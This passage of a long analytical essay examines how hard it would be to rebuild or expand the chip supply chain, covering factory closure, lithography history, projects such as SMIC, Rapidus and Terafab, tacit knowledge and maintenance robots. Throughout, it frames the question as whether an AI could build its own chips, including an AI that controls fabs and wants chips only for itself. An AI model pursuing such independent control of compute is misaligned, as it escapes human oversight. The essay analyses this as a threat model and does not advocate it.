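where x is the available amount of each input and b is the amount that each unit needs. If any x is zero, the output is zero, even if that input is as cheap as a fab's helium. To find inputs like this, an analyst would have to remove each product from the graph in turn and work out what stops. That requires an engineer's knowledge of the possible substitutes, which tables of spending don't contain.

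### Closure

People who design self-replicating factories face this problem when they estimate closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a system can make. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on a lunar factory for NASA, also ask whether the system can supply its own energy and control its own work. For parts, they require that the factory be able to make every kind, enough of each, and all of them fast enough. A chip plant that took three years to make one factory's chips would be too slow for a factory meant to copy itself every year.

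Closing one gap can open another, because a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a design starts with N kinds of part, and making each kind requires r new kinds on average. If r is less than 1, the full list has

N / (1 − r)

kinds of part. With N = 1,000 and r = 0.5, there are 2,000 kinds. With r = 0.9, there are 10,000. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Zachary point out that the list must end somewhere, because the human economy already makes all of its own machines. They did not know how small a self-sufficient economy of machines could be.

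Designers usually state closure as a share of mass. Because chips weigh very little, this can understate a factory's dependence on them, just as measuring a supply chain by spending can. A factory could reach 99.9 per cent closure by mass and still depend completely on imported chips.

### How three designs handled electronics

The factory that Freitas and Zachary worked on came out of a 1980 NASA summer study, and *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) reproduces the chapter that describes it. The lunar industry that Metzger and colleagues proposed and the small spacecraft in Borgue and Hein (2020), *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, handle electronics differently.

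| Design | Starting equipment | Closure | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA study | 100 tons | Complete in the mass estimates; not demonstrated for parts | Made on site from the start |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes at first; 12 to 41 tonnes over the whole programme | Target for electronics rises from 90 to 100 per cent between the third and sixth generations | Imports whole machines, then electronics boxes, then only chips, then nothing |
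| Borgue and Hein | A probe of about 70 kg, plus spare components | About 70 per cent | Imports computers, chips, sensors, radios, solar cells, laser optics and wiring |

A later paper puts the NASA factory's closure at only 80 per cent, but the study's own mass estimates are for a factory that makes all its components, including chips. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, allows 7 tonnes and about 20 kilowatts for the chip plant. That estimate came from a personal communication when chip features were a few micrometres wide, and a single EUV scanner now weighs more than the entire lunar factory.

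The appendix says that a rigorous proof of closure would need a full list of parts, which could take tens of thousands of hours to compile. Instead, it assumes that the average part weighs 0.1 kg, so that the factory has about a million parts, of perhaps a thousand kinds. The laser in one EUV scanner has almost half a million parts.

The NASA team did calculate whether lunar soil contained enough of each chemical element. The amount of soil that the factory must process per kilogram of new equipment is

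R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the equipment, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the factory manages to extract. The team set E at 0.93 for every element. Lunar soil is 6.8 per cent aluminium, so if aluminium made up 30 per cent of the equipment, R would be about 5. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil. If the equipment were just 0.1 per cent copper, R would be about 75. The NASA factory wraps its aluminium wires in spun basalt, which avoids the need for copper there.

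The team found that the factory would have to process 45 kg of soil per kilogram of equipment to get the 18 elements in the team's own design, and almost 3,000 kg to get a mixture of 84 elements based on American industry. But in each case it could get more than 90 per cent of what it needed from 14 kg or less, so the team suggested that it might be cheaper to settle for 90 to 95 per cent closure and import the rest, which people in the field call "vitamin parts". The calculation covers only the amount of each element. Silicon looks easy to supply because it is a fifth of lunar soil, but purifying it for chips is much harder than finding it.

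In the plan by Metzger and colleagues for a lunar industry, electronics make up about 390 kg, or 5 per cent, of the first set of machines. The third generation makes circuit boards but still imports the chips, and it also builds 80 tonnes of construction equipment for dust-free laboratories. The first lithography machines on the Moon contain chips from Earth. The percentages for electronics are targets entered into a spreadsheet, so the model isn't evidence that the industry would reach them.

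Borgue and Hein left out electronics manufacturing because the machines that print electronics weigh more than 100 kg, which is more than the whole probe, and are too complex for the probe to copy. Even so, their figure of 70 per cent is probably too high. The 47 kg they count as replicated equals the full mass of the mining equipment and the printer, plus about 2 kg of structure, but elsewhere they list the circuits and cables in that equipment among the parts to bring from Earth.

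*Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper hosted by Carleton University, suggests redesigning motors and their control electronics so that a 3D printer can make them from lunar materials. Its attempts are preliminary, and RepRap, a printer it cites as a step in this direction, can copy only its own plastic parts.

### How far a stock of chips would go

Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make everything it needs except 100 kg of chips. Its closure is 99.9 per cent. If it starts with a stock of 10 tonnes of chips, the factory and its descendants can make 100 copies before the stock runs out. Counting the original, that is 101 factories. The number of doublings is

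log₂(1 + S/c)

where S is the stock and c is the amount that each copy needs. Here it comes to 6.7. If each factory copied itself once a year, as in the NASA design, growth would stop within seven years.

Even a larger stock of 100 tonnes of chips would let the factories make only 1,000 copies, or just under ten doublings. Using a tenth as many chips in each factory would have the same effect. Both figures assume that no chips fail.

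The lunar industry that Metzger and colleagues propose would run into this limit too. In their fastest scenario, it grows to 40,000 tonnes of equipment. If 0.1 per cent of that were imported chips, the chips alone would weigh 40 tonnes, about as much as everything else they plan to launch.

An AI in the salvage case could use its leftover chips for other industry first, as long as it finished a chip plant before the chips ran short.

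### From the first transistor to EUV

The people who made the first chips had none to work with, so the strongest claim about these loops, that they make bootstrapping impossible, is false.

| Date | Step | Electronics that its builders could use |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | First transistor, made of germanium, at Bell Labs in the United States | Vacuum tubes |
| Early 1950s | Better purification and crystal growth; silicon transistors by 1954 | Vacuum tubes and a few transistors |
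| 1957–1960 | Lithography for transistors; the planar process, which builds devices into a flat silicon surface; first integrated circuits | Vacuum tubes and separate transistors |
| 1971 | Intel 4004, with features about 10 micrometres wide | Simple integrated circuits |
| 1973 | Perkin-Elmer's Micralign, which projects the mask's image instead of pressing the mask against the wafer | Integrated circuits |
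| 1978 | GCA's wafer stepper, which prints a wafer one small area at a time, with features of about a micrometre | Minicomputers and early microprocessors |
| Mid-1990s | Volume production with 248 nm lasers | Microprocessors with millions of transistors |
| 2000s | 193 nm lasers, then immersion | Large groups of computers to correct masks |
| 2019 | EUV in volume production | Chips printed with DUV light |

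Chips entered their own supply chain gradually. Even the minicomputer that controlled a stepper didn't strictly need chips, since the American company DEC had built its PDP-8 from separate transistors in 1965. Much later, the first EUV scanners can't have contained any chips printed with EUV light.

This history is weaker evidence for the bare-ground case, because the engineers of 1947 could buy steel, glass, chemicals and electricity. Makers of vacuum tubes already had good pumps, and wartime work on radar had taught chemists to purify germanium and silicon. An AI with only raw materials would have to build some equivalent of all this before it could take the first step in the table.

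### Which steps could a builder skip?

Getting from the first transistor to EUV took 72 years, but much of that time went into discovering what would work. A builder who already knew the results could skip germanium, start with the planar process in silicon, and avoid failed projects such as the long effort in the 1980s and 1990s to print chips with X-rays. In the early 1960s, the electrical behavior of some transistors drifted, and engineers took years to find that the main cause was traces of sodium, which an AI could learn from a textbook.

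A builder could probably skip some wavelengths as well. A 193 nm scanner needs its own laser, lenses and resist, and none of them has to come from a 248 nm scanner. Purification doesn't depend on earlier chips either. The Siemens process dates from the 1950s, so the builder could aim for very pure silicon from the start.

Control electronics are harder to skip, because faster and more precise tools need faster circuits. The laser interferometer that tracks a scanner's stage produces one cycle for every 316 nm of movement. When the stage moves at 10 cm a second, electronics that count whole cycles have to count about 316,000 a second, which vacuum tubes could do. To track thousandths of a cycle with the stage moving at a metre a second, the electronics have to follow more than 3 billion steps a second. Mask correction also needs far more computing as features get smaller.

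A plausible short route might therefore have four stages: simple chips with features of several micrometres, then steppers with mercury lamps, then 193 nm immersion scanners, and finally EUV, if still wanted. The first stage could go quickly. A process with ten mask layers, at one to two days per layer, takes 10 to 20 days per wafer. Six rounds of trial and correction would take two to four months if the analysis took no time. At 28 nm, six rounds would take eight to twenty months. Neither estimate includes building the tools, which could easily take longer.

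Bigger jumps also make faults harder to find. If a fab replaces one tool and its wafers start to fail, engineers can check that tool first, but if every tool is new, the fault could be anywhere, and one fault may mask another. A builder might add an intermediate stage just to test some of the equipment on a process that already worked.

An AI would have an advantage over the engineers of 1947 because it would already have the chips it runs on. It could use the same processors to design circuits and correct masks. It might run short of power transistors, motor controllers and image sensors first, since every new robot and machine would need them. Manufacturers have made useful versions of all three with features of a micrometre or more. The AI could therefore begin with a fairly crude fab that made these parts, and save its advanced processors for work that required them.

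## How hard has it been for people to rebuild the chain?

No country has rebuilt the whole chip supply chain alone. Several governments and companies have tried to rebuild parts of it, and their results give some idea of how long the work takes people. Announcements are a poor guide to progress because a working transistor or a beam of EUV light can come years before a chip that a customer can buy. The table shows where six attempts ended or where they stood in early December 2026.

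| Attempt | Starting point | Money | Outside help | Time | Chips delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet copying | A large state electronics industry | Unknown | Western chips, documents and smuggled tools | Early 1960s to 1991 | Many, usually years after the originals |
| China's advanced chips | Fabs that made 28 nm chips | State funds of about $100 billion for the whole industry | ASML's DUV scanners, engineers from Taiwan | 2017 to 2021 for the first 7 nm chips | Yes, including phone processors |
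| China's EUV scanner | Research institutes and old ASML parts | Not public | Former ASML engineers | Since about 2019 | None |
| TSMC in Arizona | A process already running in Taiwan | $12 billion at first, later $165 billion planned | TSMC's own staff and suppliers | 2020 to 2024 | Yes |
| Rapidus | No fab | 2.6 trillion yen from the state | IBM's 2 nm process | Since 2022 | None |
| Terafab | No fab | $55 billion to $119 billion planned | Intel's 14A process | Since March 2026 | None |

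### Soviet copies

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union made Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow, the centre of its microelectronics industry. Soviet engineers copied an integrated circuit from Texas Instruments, and copying gradually became the state's main strategy. Intel introduced its 8080 processor in 1974, and a Soviet version followed a few years later.

To copy a chip, engineers dissolve its package in acid and photograph the top layer under a microscope. They strip that layer away, photograph the next one, and continue down to the silicon. They can then redraw the masks from the photographs. But the photographs don't show how hot the furnace was, how pure the gases were or how long each etch lasted. The engineers have to find those settings by experiment, on whatever tools they have.

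Soviet spies stole documents, and front companies bought Western tools despite export controls. Even so, Western estimates in the 1980s generally put the Soviet industry several years behind the West. East Germany, a Soviet ally, presented a one-megabit memory chip in 1988 but made only tens of thousands before German reunification in 1990, while Japanese companies were making millions a month.

Copying fails mainly when the copier has to keep up with competitors. If copying a chip takes five years and a new generation appears every three, the copier always stays at least one generation behind. An AI with no competitors could accept that delay. The Soviet record shows that a large state could reproduce complicated chips without help from the companies that designed them. But the Soviet Union had an industrial economy and a huge workforce, so its record gives little support to the idea that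 an AI could do the same starting with no industry.

### Advanced chips without EUV

ASML has never sold an EUV scanner to a customer in China, because of export controls. Chinese chipmakers print fine patterns with DUV immersion scanners instead, and use a trick called self-aligned double patterning:

1. The fab prints parallel lines in a temporary material.
2. It coats them with a thin film, which covers their tops and sides and the floor between them.
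3. An etcher that cuts straight down removes the film from the tops and the floor but leaves it on the sides.
4. The fab dissolves the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line stood, so there are twice as many features in the same space.
5. An etcher uses the walls as a stencil to cut the pattern into the layer below.

The thickness of the film sets the width of the walls, so they can be narrower than anything the scanner could print. One round turns 43 nm lines, about the limit for a single immersion exposure, into lines of about 21 nm, and a second round gives about 11 nm. At the 5 nm node the finest wires are 36 nm apart from center to center, so with equal gaps the lines are 18 nm wide, and a fab would normally need the second round. Because the method produces only long parallel lines, the fab then needs more masks to cut them in the right places. Every extra pass takes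 time and can misalign the pattern or leave a defect.

China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, got much of its expertise from people who had worked elsewhere. Its founder, Richard Chang, had spent two decades at Texas Instruments and recruited heavily in Taiwan. TSMC sued SMIC over trade secrets, and SMIC paid to settle. In 2017 SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, a former research leader at TSMC who had since worked for Samsung. SMIC was making 28 nm chips at the time. It began producing 14 nm chips in 2019 and was shipping simple 7 nm chips by 2021. In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei put a 7 nm SMIC processor in a phone.

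Huawei and SMIC's best chip of late 2025, the Kirin 9030 Pro, performed about as well as the processor in a three-year-old flagship Android phone, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Kwang and Lee's *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*. Huawei launched phones with a newer generation of Kirin chips on 1 October 2026. The company also expects to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

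SMIC's achievement is evidence that a chipmaker can move beyond old nodes without the best machines. It is weaker evidence that China can do without foreign machines, because SMIC printed these chips on imported scanners. China still accounted for about 16 per cent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

### Chinese lithography machines

China has begun making its own immersion DUV scanners, according to an anonymous source in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin). The state-owned manufacturer, Aishengna, absorbed teams from older lithography firms and reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), which also finds Chinese toolmakers much stronger in etching and deposition. Potkin's source expected the new scanners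 to need more testing. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that high-volume production depends on yield, alignment and reliability over thousands of wafers, which a few machines can't demonstrate.

The EUV project is further from production. In December 2025, Potkin's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* described a prototype that a team in Shenzhen had completed early that year. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, partly with components salvaged from older ones. It filled nearly an entire factory floor because the team couldn't get enough power from a machine the size of ASML's. The prototype had produced EUV light but no working chips, and its optics were far behind ZEISS's. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

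ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with EUV reached the market in 2019. If China met the 2030 date, it would do in five years what took ASML eighteen. That is conceivable, since its engineers know the method works and can take real parts apart. But the experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalls the excitement over a Chinese 193 nm machine a few years ago but has not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

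The latest announcement, made in 2026 by a startup called Langdao Silex, concerns only the light source. The company says its prototype produces more than 15 watts of EUV light and runs for over 100 hours, but it didn't switch the machine on for visitors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. It also seems to measure the power at the plasma, before a mirror collects any of the light. Early sources from the American company Cymer delivered up to 11 usable watts in 2012, seven years before chips made with EUV went on sale.

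An ASML scanner with a 600-watt light source exposes 220 wafers an hour. If speed is proportional to power, a scanner with 10 usable watts would expose nearly four an hour, or about 88 a day. For a process with 25 EUV layers, that is enough to finish three or four wafers a day. A commercial chipmaker would go bankrupt at that rate, but it might be enough for an AI that only wanted to replace worn-out processors, provided that it also had the mirrors.

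### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's factory in Arizona shows how long the work takes even when the builder already knows how. In May 2020 TSMC announced a $12 billion fab there, with production planned for 2024. Construction began in 2021. In 2023 the company put production off until 2025, saying it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the tools, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. In the end it began volume production of 4 nm chips in late 2024. It has since raised its planned investment to $165 billion, to cover several more fabs, packaging plants and a research centre.

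TSMC moved people as well as machines to Arizona. It sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for up to 18 months of training, and in 2024 about half of the Arizona staff had come from Taiwan. The company says yields in Arizona are comparable to those in Taiwan, which suggests that a chipmaker can transfer its know-how overseas if it sends enough people.

TSMC's Arizona fab used an existing process and machines from the usual suppliers, so the roughly three and a half years it took from construction to production is a fair estimate for copying a working fab in an unfamiliar place. The fab still depended on Taiwan. When it made its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in 2025, the chips had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

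### Rapidus

Rapidus had money and access to the same tools, but no experience of running a fab. Japanese companies had stopped developing logic processes at about 40 nm before Rapidus started in 2022. The Japanese government has provided 2.6 trillion yen (roughly $16 billion), according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). IBM had developed a 2 nm process in its laboratory, and Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to the United States to learn it.

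Rapidus's first transistors worked in July 2025. A year later it was supposed to have working SRAM, the fast memory built into nearly every processor. An SRAM cell normally stores one bit with six transistors, so making one tests whether neighbouring transistors and their wiring work together. According to anonymous sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, Rapidus still had no working SRAM by November 2026 and was also struggling with contamination in its cleanroom. It is unclear from the reports whether single cells fail or only large arrays do, and an array might need only a few more corrections.

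If the reports are accurate, they suggest that a fast production cycle isn't enough. Rapidus promises to make each wafer in 50 days. Allowing ten more days to analyse each result, it could have completed eight rounds between July 2025 and November 2026. Either its wafers have taken much longer than promised, or eight rounds weren't enough for a new team to get from transistors to memory.

Hardwareluxx's *Probleme bei der SRAM-Fertigung* reports that Rapidus is several months behind schedule. The company still plans to make some chips by March 2028, but it has put off others until the year ending in March 2029 or later. It attributes the postponement to more complicated requests from customers, according to UA.News' *Rapidus delays mass production of some advanced chips until 2029*.

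Rapidus also needs customers, and in July it had no committed buyer for large volumes, Tom's Hardware reported. An executive at one potential customer worried that a company that left TSMC might not be able to go back if Rapidus failed, according to Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026). An AI making chips for its own use wouldn't have to find buyers.

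### Terafab

Elon Musk, whose companies include Tesla and SpaceX, announced Terafab in March 2026. He wants a single site in Texas to make, package and test processors and memory, and eventually to supply a terawatt of computing power a year. In May, SpaceX estimated the cost at at least $55 billion, and possibly $119 billion with later phases (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant*, 2026). The same month, SpaceX warned investors that it had no binding terms with its partners and might never achieve its aims for the project (Electrek, 2026).

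Terafab's $16.8 billion first phase was the largest non-residential construction project to start in the United States in October, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026) reports that photographs from late November show buildings going up, and that a smaller research fab in Austin is due to make a test chip with SRAM in May or June 2027. But Terafab hasn't made any chips, and Tesla has sent the design of its next processor to TSMC and Samsung.

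On 20 October Musk told investors that he was aiming for volume chip production at SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab by the third quarter of 2028, with "big error bars", according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). Four weeks later he gave the target as the end of 2028 (聯合新聞網's *馬斯克開金口 Terafab明年6月試產首顆測試晶片*). Terafab is supposed to use Intel's 14A process, which Intel expects to bring to high volume only in 2029, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon’s Terafab Is Moving at “Light Speed”* (2026). To meet either target, Musk's companies would have to run the process at scale before Intel does.

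Musk is hiring experienced people where he can. Terafab hired Gary Jiang, who had spent 18 years at Intel and run fabs in Arizona (Zafar, 2026, *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*). It is unclear how much Intel will help, because a licence to use a process may not include the people who can run it. *Can Elon Musk's Terafab turn chip independence into reality* (Hsiao) points out that even if everything works, the site will depend on ASML and outside suppliers of chemicals and wafers.

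### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people use but haven't written down. In a fab, much of it concerns individual machines. When technicians clean an etcher, for example, they change how its walls react with the plasma, so the next few wafers etch at the wrong rate. They run spare wafers first to recoat the walls, which they call seasoning the chamber. How many they need can depend on which parts they replaced and what the chamber processed last. An experienced technician may also know which of six supposedly identical etchers runs slightly fast, or which alarm usually means a dirty sensor.

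People could write down most of this knowledge, but it stays out of textbooks because it is secret, dull or true of only one machine. An AI could learn it from good records. Other skills are harder to put into words, such as feeling that a seal hasn't seated properly, and an AI would need practice or recordings of people at work to learn them.

Some important details are unknown even to the people who do the work. Intel handles this with a policy called Copy Exactly. Its engineers develop a process in one fab, then reproduce everything that might affect it in the next, down to details such as tool models and pipe lengths. They need a strong reason to change anything. They then check that the gases and chemicals arrive in the same condition, that each tool produces the same film thicknesses and etch rates, and that the finished chips give the same test results.

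Intel's policy of copying everything means that engineers don't have to know which details matter. If two fabs differ in 200 small ways, and a particular pair of those differences causes a fault, engineers might have to consider 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs to find it. Intel also brings staff from the new fab to work at the original one before production moves, so that they learn the working habits there as well as the recipe.

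An AI expanding the existing industry could use the same policy, as long as the toolmakers kept supplying the same tools. An AI in the intact-plant case would start with exact copies of everything, but they would gradually stop matching as it replaced worn parts with parts it made itself. An AI in the bare-ground case would have no working fab to copy.

A manufacturing process can be hard to rebuild because it depends on a detail nobody knew about. The US government stopped making Fogbank, a classified material used in nuclear weapons, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, engineers rebuilt the process, but the product didn't work properly. After years of delay, careful chemical analysis showed that the old process had relied on an impurity in one of its ingredients, which modern purification removed. The original workers hadn't known this either, so interviewing them would not have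 solved the problem.

China's EUV project has relied on former ASML engineers, without whom reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible, according to people familiar with the project whom Potkin interviewed. Recruits received signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000, and some worked under false names. The project also has about 100 recent graduates who take apart and reassemble lithography parts. A camera above each desk films the work to document how the parts fit together. A robot might one day learn to assemble the parts from recordings like these.

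### If every chip worker vanished

Lee imagines the rest of humanity having to restart the fabs with only the machines and textbooks, and nobody to teach them. He thinks this could take decades because thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things about particular machines. He doesn't claim to know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

No real attempt has faced those conditions. SMIC, TSMC and even the Chinese EUV team had people who had done the work before, and Rapidus had IBM's help. But a fab's computers hold the recipes for every step, the maintenance logs and the measurements from earlier wafers. If those survived, the newcomers would start with the right settings for thousands of steps, though they would have to learn how to keep them right.

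At the earlier estimate of 130 days per round of trial and correction, including the analysis, two decades would allow 56 consecutive rounds. Capable people with the old recipes seem unlikely to need that many to get one fab working. Lee's figure is more plausible if the newcomers can't start wafers at all for much of that time. In Lee's scenario, the people who make photoresist, masks and spare parts have vanished too. A resist maker needs a working fab to test its product, and the fab needs a working resist before it can test anything else. Leftover stocks would help for a while, though some resists keep for only months.

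A few years for one older production line and decades for the whole leading-edge industry therefore both seem possible.

One of Cotra's two replies is that AI systems may already have learned the know-how before anyone vanishes, because companies can profit by training them to do what the Taiwanese worker does. Lee wonders where the large profit would come from, since fabs have probably automated most routine tasks already and might not run much faster without people. Cotra answers that it would come from building more fabs, which AI companies badly want. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects that America is short of expertise that is hard to write down. If so, that partly helps Cotra's case, because the scarcer the expertise is, the more a chipmaker would pay for an AI that had it.

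However, this kind of training requires access to chipmakers' recipes, which they guard from competitors and may not want to give to an AI company. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, also raised the problem of suppliers further back in the chain, where there may be less reason to automate each specialised job. Cotra expects general-purpose robots, trained on a broad range of physical tasks, to do those jobs. If they can't, an AI with expert knowledge of etching could still lose production because it hadn't been trained to repair a kiln at a quartz plant.

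Cotra's other reply is that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the missing knowledge by reading textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by experiment. Lee's human survivors could do that too, so the reply depends on how much better an AI would be at choosing experiments. An AI can't make a wafer finish sooner, but it might identify a problem from one failed wafer when a new engineer would need five.

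An AI could also be copied, an advantage that neither reply mentions. TSMC had to train each recruit separately and fly experienced people to Arizona. Once one AI had learned to season a particular model of etcher, the company or AI running it could copy it to every fab that uses the same etcher. The copies would still have to adjust what they know to each machine, but nobody would have to spend 18 months learning it again.

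### Obstacles that an AI would and would not share

Some of the obstacles to these attempts have been political, commercial or organizational rather than technical. China has had to work around export controls, and the secrecy of its EUV project keeps its teams from knowing about each other's work. Rapidus needs customers, and TSMC needed American building workers and permits. A company also needs a high enough yield to make money while its competitors improve every year. An AI that controlled the plants and wanted chips only for itself could ignore most of these obstacles. It could also share everything it learned between sites and settle for an older process.

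Every attempt to rebuild the chain could draw on a working world economy. TSMC, Rapidus and SMIC bought scanners from ASML and materials from established suppliers. The Shenzhen team bought old parts at auctions and through middlemen. Even the Soviet Union, which came closest to making everything itself, had the mines, power stations and machine factories of a whole bloc. China has a billion people and has spent more than a decade and roughly $100 billion of state money on its chip industry, but it still buys many of its most important tools abroad.

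The Arizona fab is therefore the best guide to the expansion case, because an AI helping the existing industry would also have experienced staff and normal suppliers. Unless the AI can build or install tools much faster, a few years per new site is a reasonable starting estimate. Rapidus and Terafab are partial guides to the intact-plant case, because both involve new people taking over an existing process, but neither is finished. China's EUV project resembles one part of the salvage case, since its engineers are trying to make new machines out of old ones. None of the six attempts started from anything close to bare ground.

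## Which jobs in the chain still need people?

Machines already do most of the repetitive work in the chip supply chain. People mostly do the work that varies each time, such as repairs, installation and handling awkward objects. An AI could plan and supervise through software alone, but for physical jobs it would need robots or people who followed its instructions.

### From mines to finished tools

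Some large mines are highly automated. In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains, which staff supervise from Perth, about 1,500 km away. People at the mines still change tyres, repair engines and load explosives into drill holes. Driverless trucks pay off best when dozens of them share the same roads, so a small quartz or fluorspar pit has less reason to buy them.

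Refineries and chemical plants need few people during normal operation. Control software holds temperatures, pressures and flows steady while a handful of operators watch from a control room. Others walk through the plant to take samples, turn manual valves and look for leaks. Plants shut down every few years for an overhaul, when a large refinery may bring in more than a thousand contractors to open, clean and inspect its vessels. Polysilicon plants need manual work more often because the Siemens process makes silicon in batches. After each batch, workers open the reactor and remove the silicon rods, and at some plants workers break the rods up with hammers.

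Toolmakers build too few machines to justify much automation. A car factory can finish 48 cars in an hour, so programming a robot for a single weld is worthwhile. ASML sold 48 EUV scanners in all of 2025, and people assemble them. The company has more than 40,000 employees, though many of them design machines or maintain the ones already in fabs. ASML ships a high-NA scanner in pieces, and installing one at a customer's fab has taken about 250 engineers six months. In the expansion case, toolmakers might sell enough machines to make automating more of this work worthwhile.

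### Moving wafers and repairing tools

In a modern fab, wafers travel in sealed plastic boxes that each hold 25. Vehicles on ceiling rails lower each box onto a shelf at the front of a tool, where a small robot unloads the wafers. The industry standardized the dimensions of the box and the shelf, so the same vehicle can serve an etcher from one company and a scanner from another. Nobody has had to intervene at the front of the tools since these systems arrived in the early 2000s, according to SEMICON Taiwan's *Transforming semiconductor manufacturing & sustainability by automating preventative maintenance using robotics*, a summary of a talk by Russell Dover of Lam Research. Dover finds little or no automation behind the tools, where maintenance happens.

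Even transport within fabs is not fully automated. People in modern fabs still unpack products and move materials between floors, and in older fabs they push wafers on carts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*.

Repairs are much less predictable than transport. The first sign of trouble might be a few extra particles on a wafer, or an etch rate that has drifted by 2 per cent. The cause could be a worn seal, a leaking valve, a failing power supply, deposits on the chamber wall or a bad sensor. A job advertisement from Micron asks technicians to trace mechanical, electrical, vacuum, radio-frequency and automation faults. If they have to open an etcher, they go through roughly these steps:

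1. They shut off the process gases and flush the chamber with nitrogen, because some of the gases are poisonous.
2. They lock off the electricity, wait for the chamber to cool and let in air.
3. They unbolt the lid and remove the worn parts, which may be stuck.
4. They clean off the deposits without scratching the walls.
5. They fit new parts and seals, then tighten the bolts evenly.
6. They pump the air out again, which can take hours, and check for leaks with helium.
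7. They season the chamber and run test wafers before production resumes.

A hair on a seal can cause a leak, and a part that sits slightly crooked can spoil the edge of every wafer.

Fab tools need frequent maintenance. A wafer-handling robot in a vacuum chamber is rated for 11 million cycles. At 86,000 moves a day, it would fail after about 127 days, and fabs service it every 90 days, as Pannese of PDF Solutions explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Predictive Maintenance To Boost IC Manufacturing Efficiency*. A fab with 2,000 of these robots would have to service about 22 of them a day.

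In the intact-plant case, these intervals mean the AI would need repair robots and spare parts within weeks. If every technician vanished, the robots that were just due for service would start to fail after about 37 days. If the rating is accurate, nearly all of them would have failed after 127 days.

TSMC had 83,825 employees at the end of 2024, including 40,477 professionals and 24,404 technicians. If an AI took over the work of everyone except the technicians, TSMC would still need more than 24,000 people, plus the outside contractors and toolmakers' engineers who work in its fabs. This assumption overstates what an AI could replace, since some engineers also work on tools by hand.

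### Robots that look after tools

The best-known repair robot is Lam Research's Dextro, an arm on a mobile base. It has attachments for three jobs on Lam's etchers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*. It fits replacement parts more than twice as accurately as a person, tightens the bolts that seal the vacuum, which people get wrong about 5 per cent of the time, and cleans deposits off the chamber walls. In the fabs that use it, Dextro looks after 50 to 100 chambers that need monthly maintenance, according to Notebookcheck. *Lam Research's Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency* (Oitzman, 2024) reports that several advanced fabs had deployed it by the time Lam announced it. The performance figures come from Lam, which sells the robot. Technicians still operate Dextro and decide what needs repairing.

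Inspection robots also have a record of sustained work. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, uses Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, on the floors that house pumps and other support equipment. Between April and mid-November 2026, two Spots in Singapore walked nearly 900 km, made more than 90,000 inspections and completed 99 per cent of their missions successfully, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026). Spot can find a pump that is running hot, but a person has to fix it. At Intel, AI agents help plan maintenance on compressors and ultrapure water systems while people oversee every step, according to SEMI, the chip industry's main association.

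In the summer of 2025, SEMI and its Korean partners asked 79 people at Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and other companies how long it would take to automate routine maintenance. About half said ten years, and the average was 8.23 years, according to 아시아경제's *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야"*. By that average, the date would be late 2033, but Samsung and SK Hynix both plan to have an autonomous fab by 2030. In the survey, 87.3 per cent of respondents named equipment not designed for automation as a major obstacle, according to SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*. More than 97 per cent of the logistics for spare parts, such as packaging and delivery, is also unsuited to robots, Shim says in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler*.

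SEMI argues that the remaining problem is a lack of common standards rather than technology. SEMI writes standards, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and I think it is only half right. Standards matter this much because present robots adapt so poorly. A person can repair a badly laid-out tool, and so could a robot with a person's abilities. Work on the standards has barely begun. *New Standards Initiatives Kicks Off in Japan TC Chapters* (Hirabara, 2026) announced new groups for the safety and communications of maintenance robots only in April. In the expansion case, new fabs could buy tools designed for robots from the start, but an AI that inherited today's fabs would have to work on the tools already in them.

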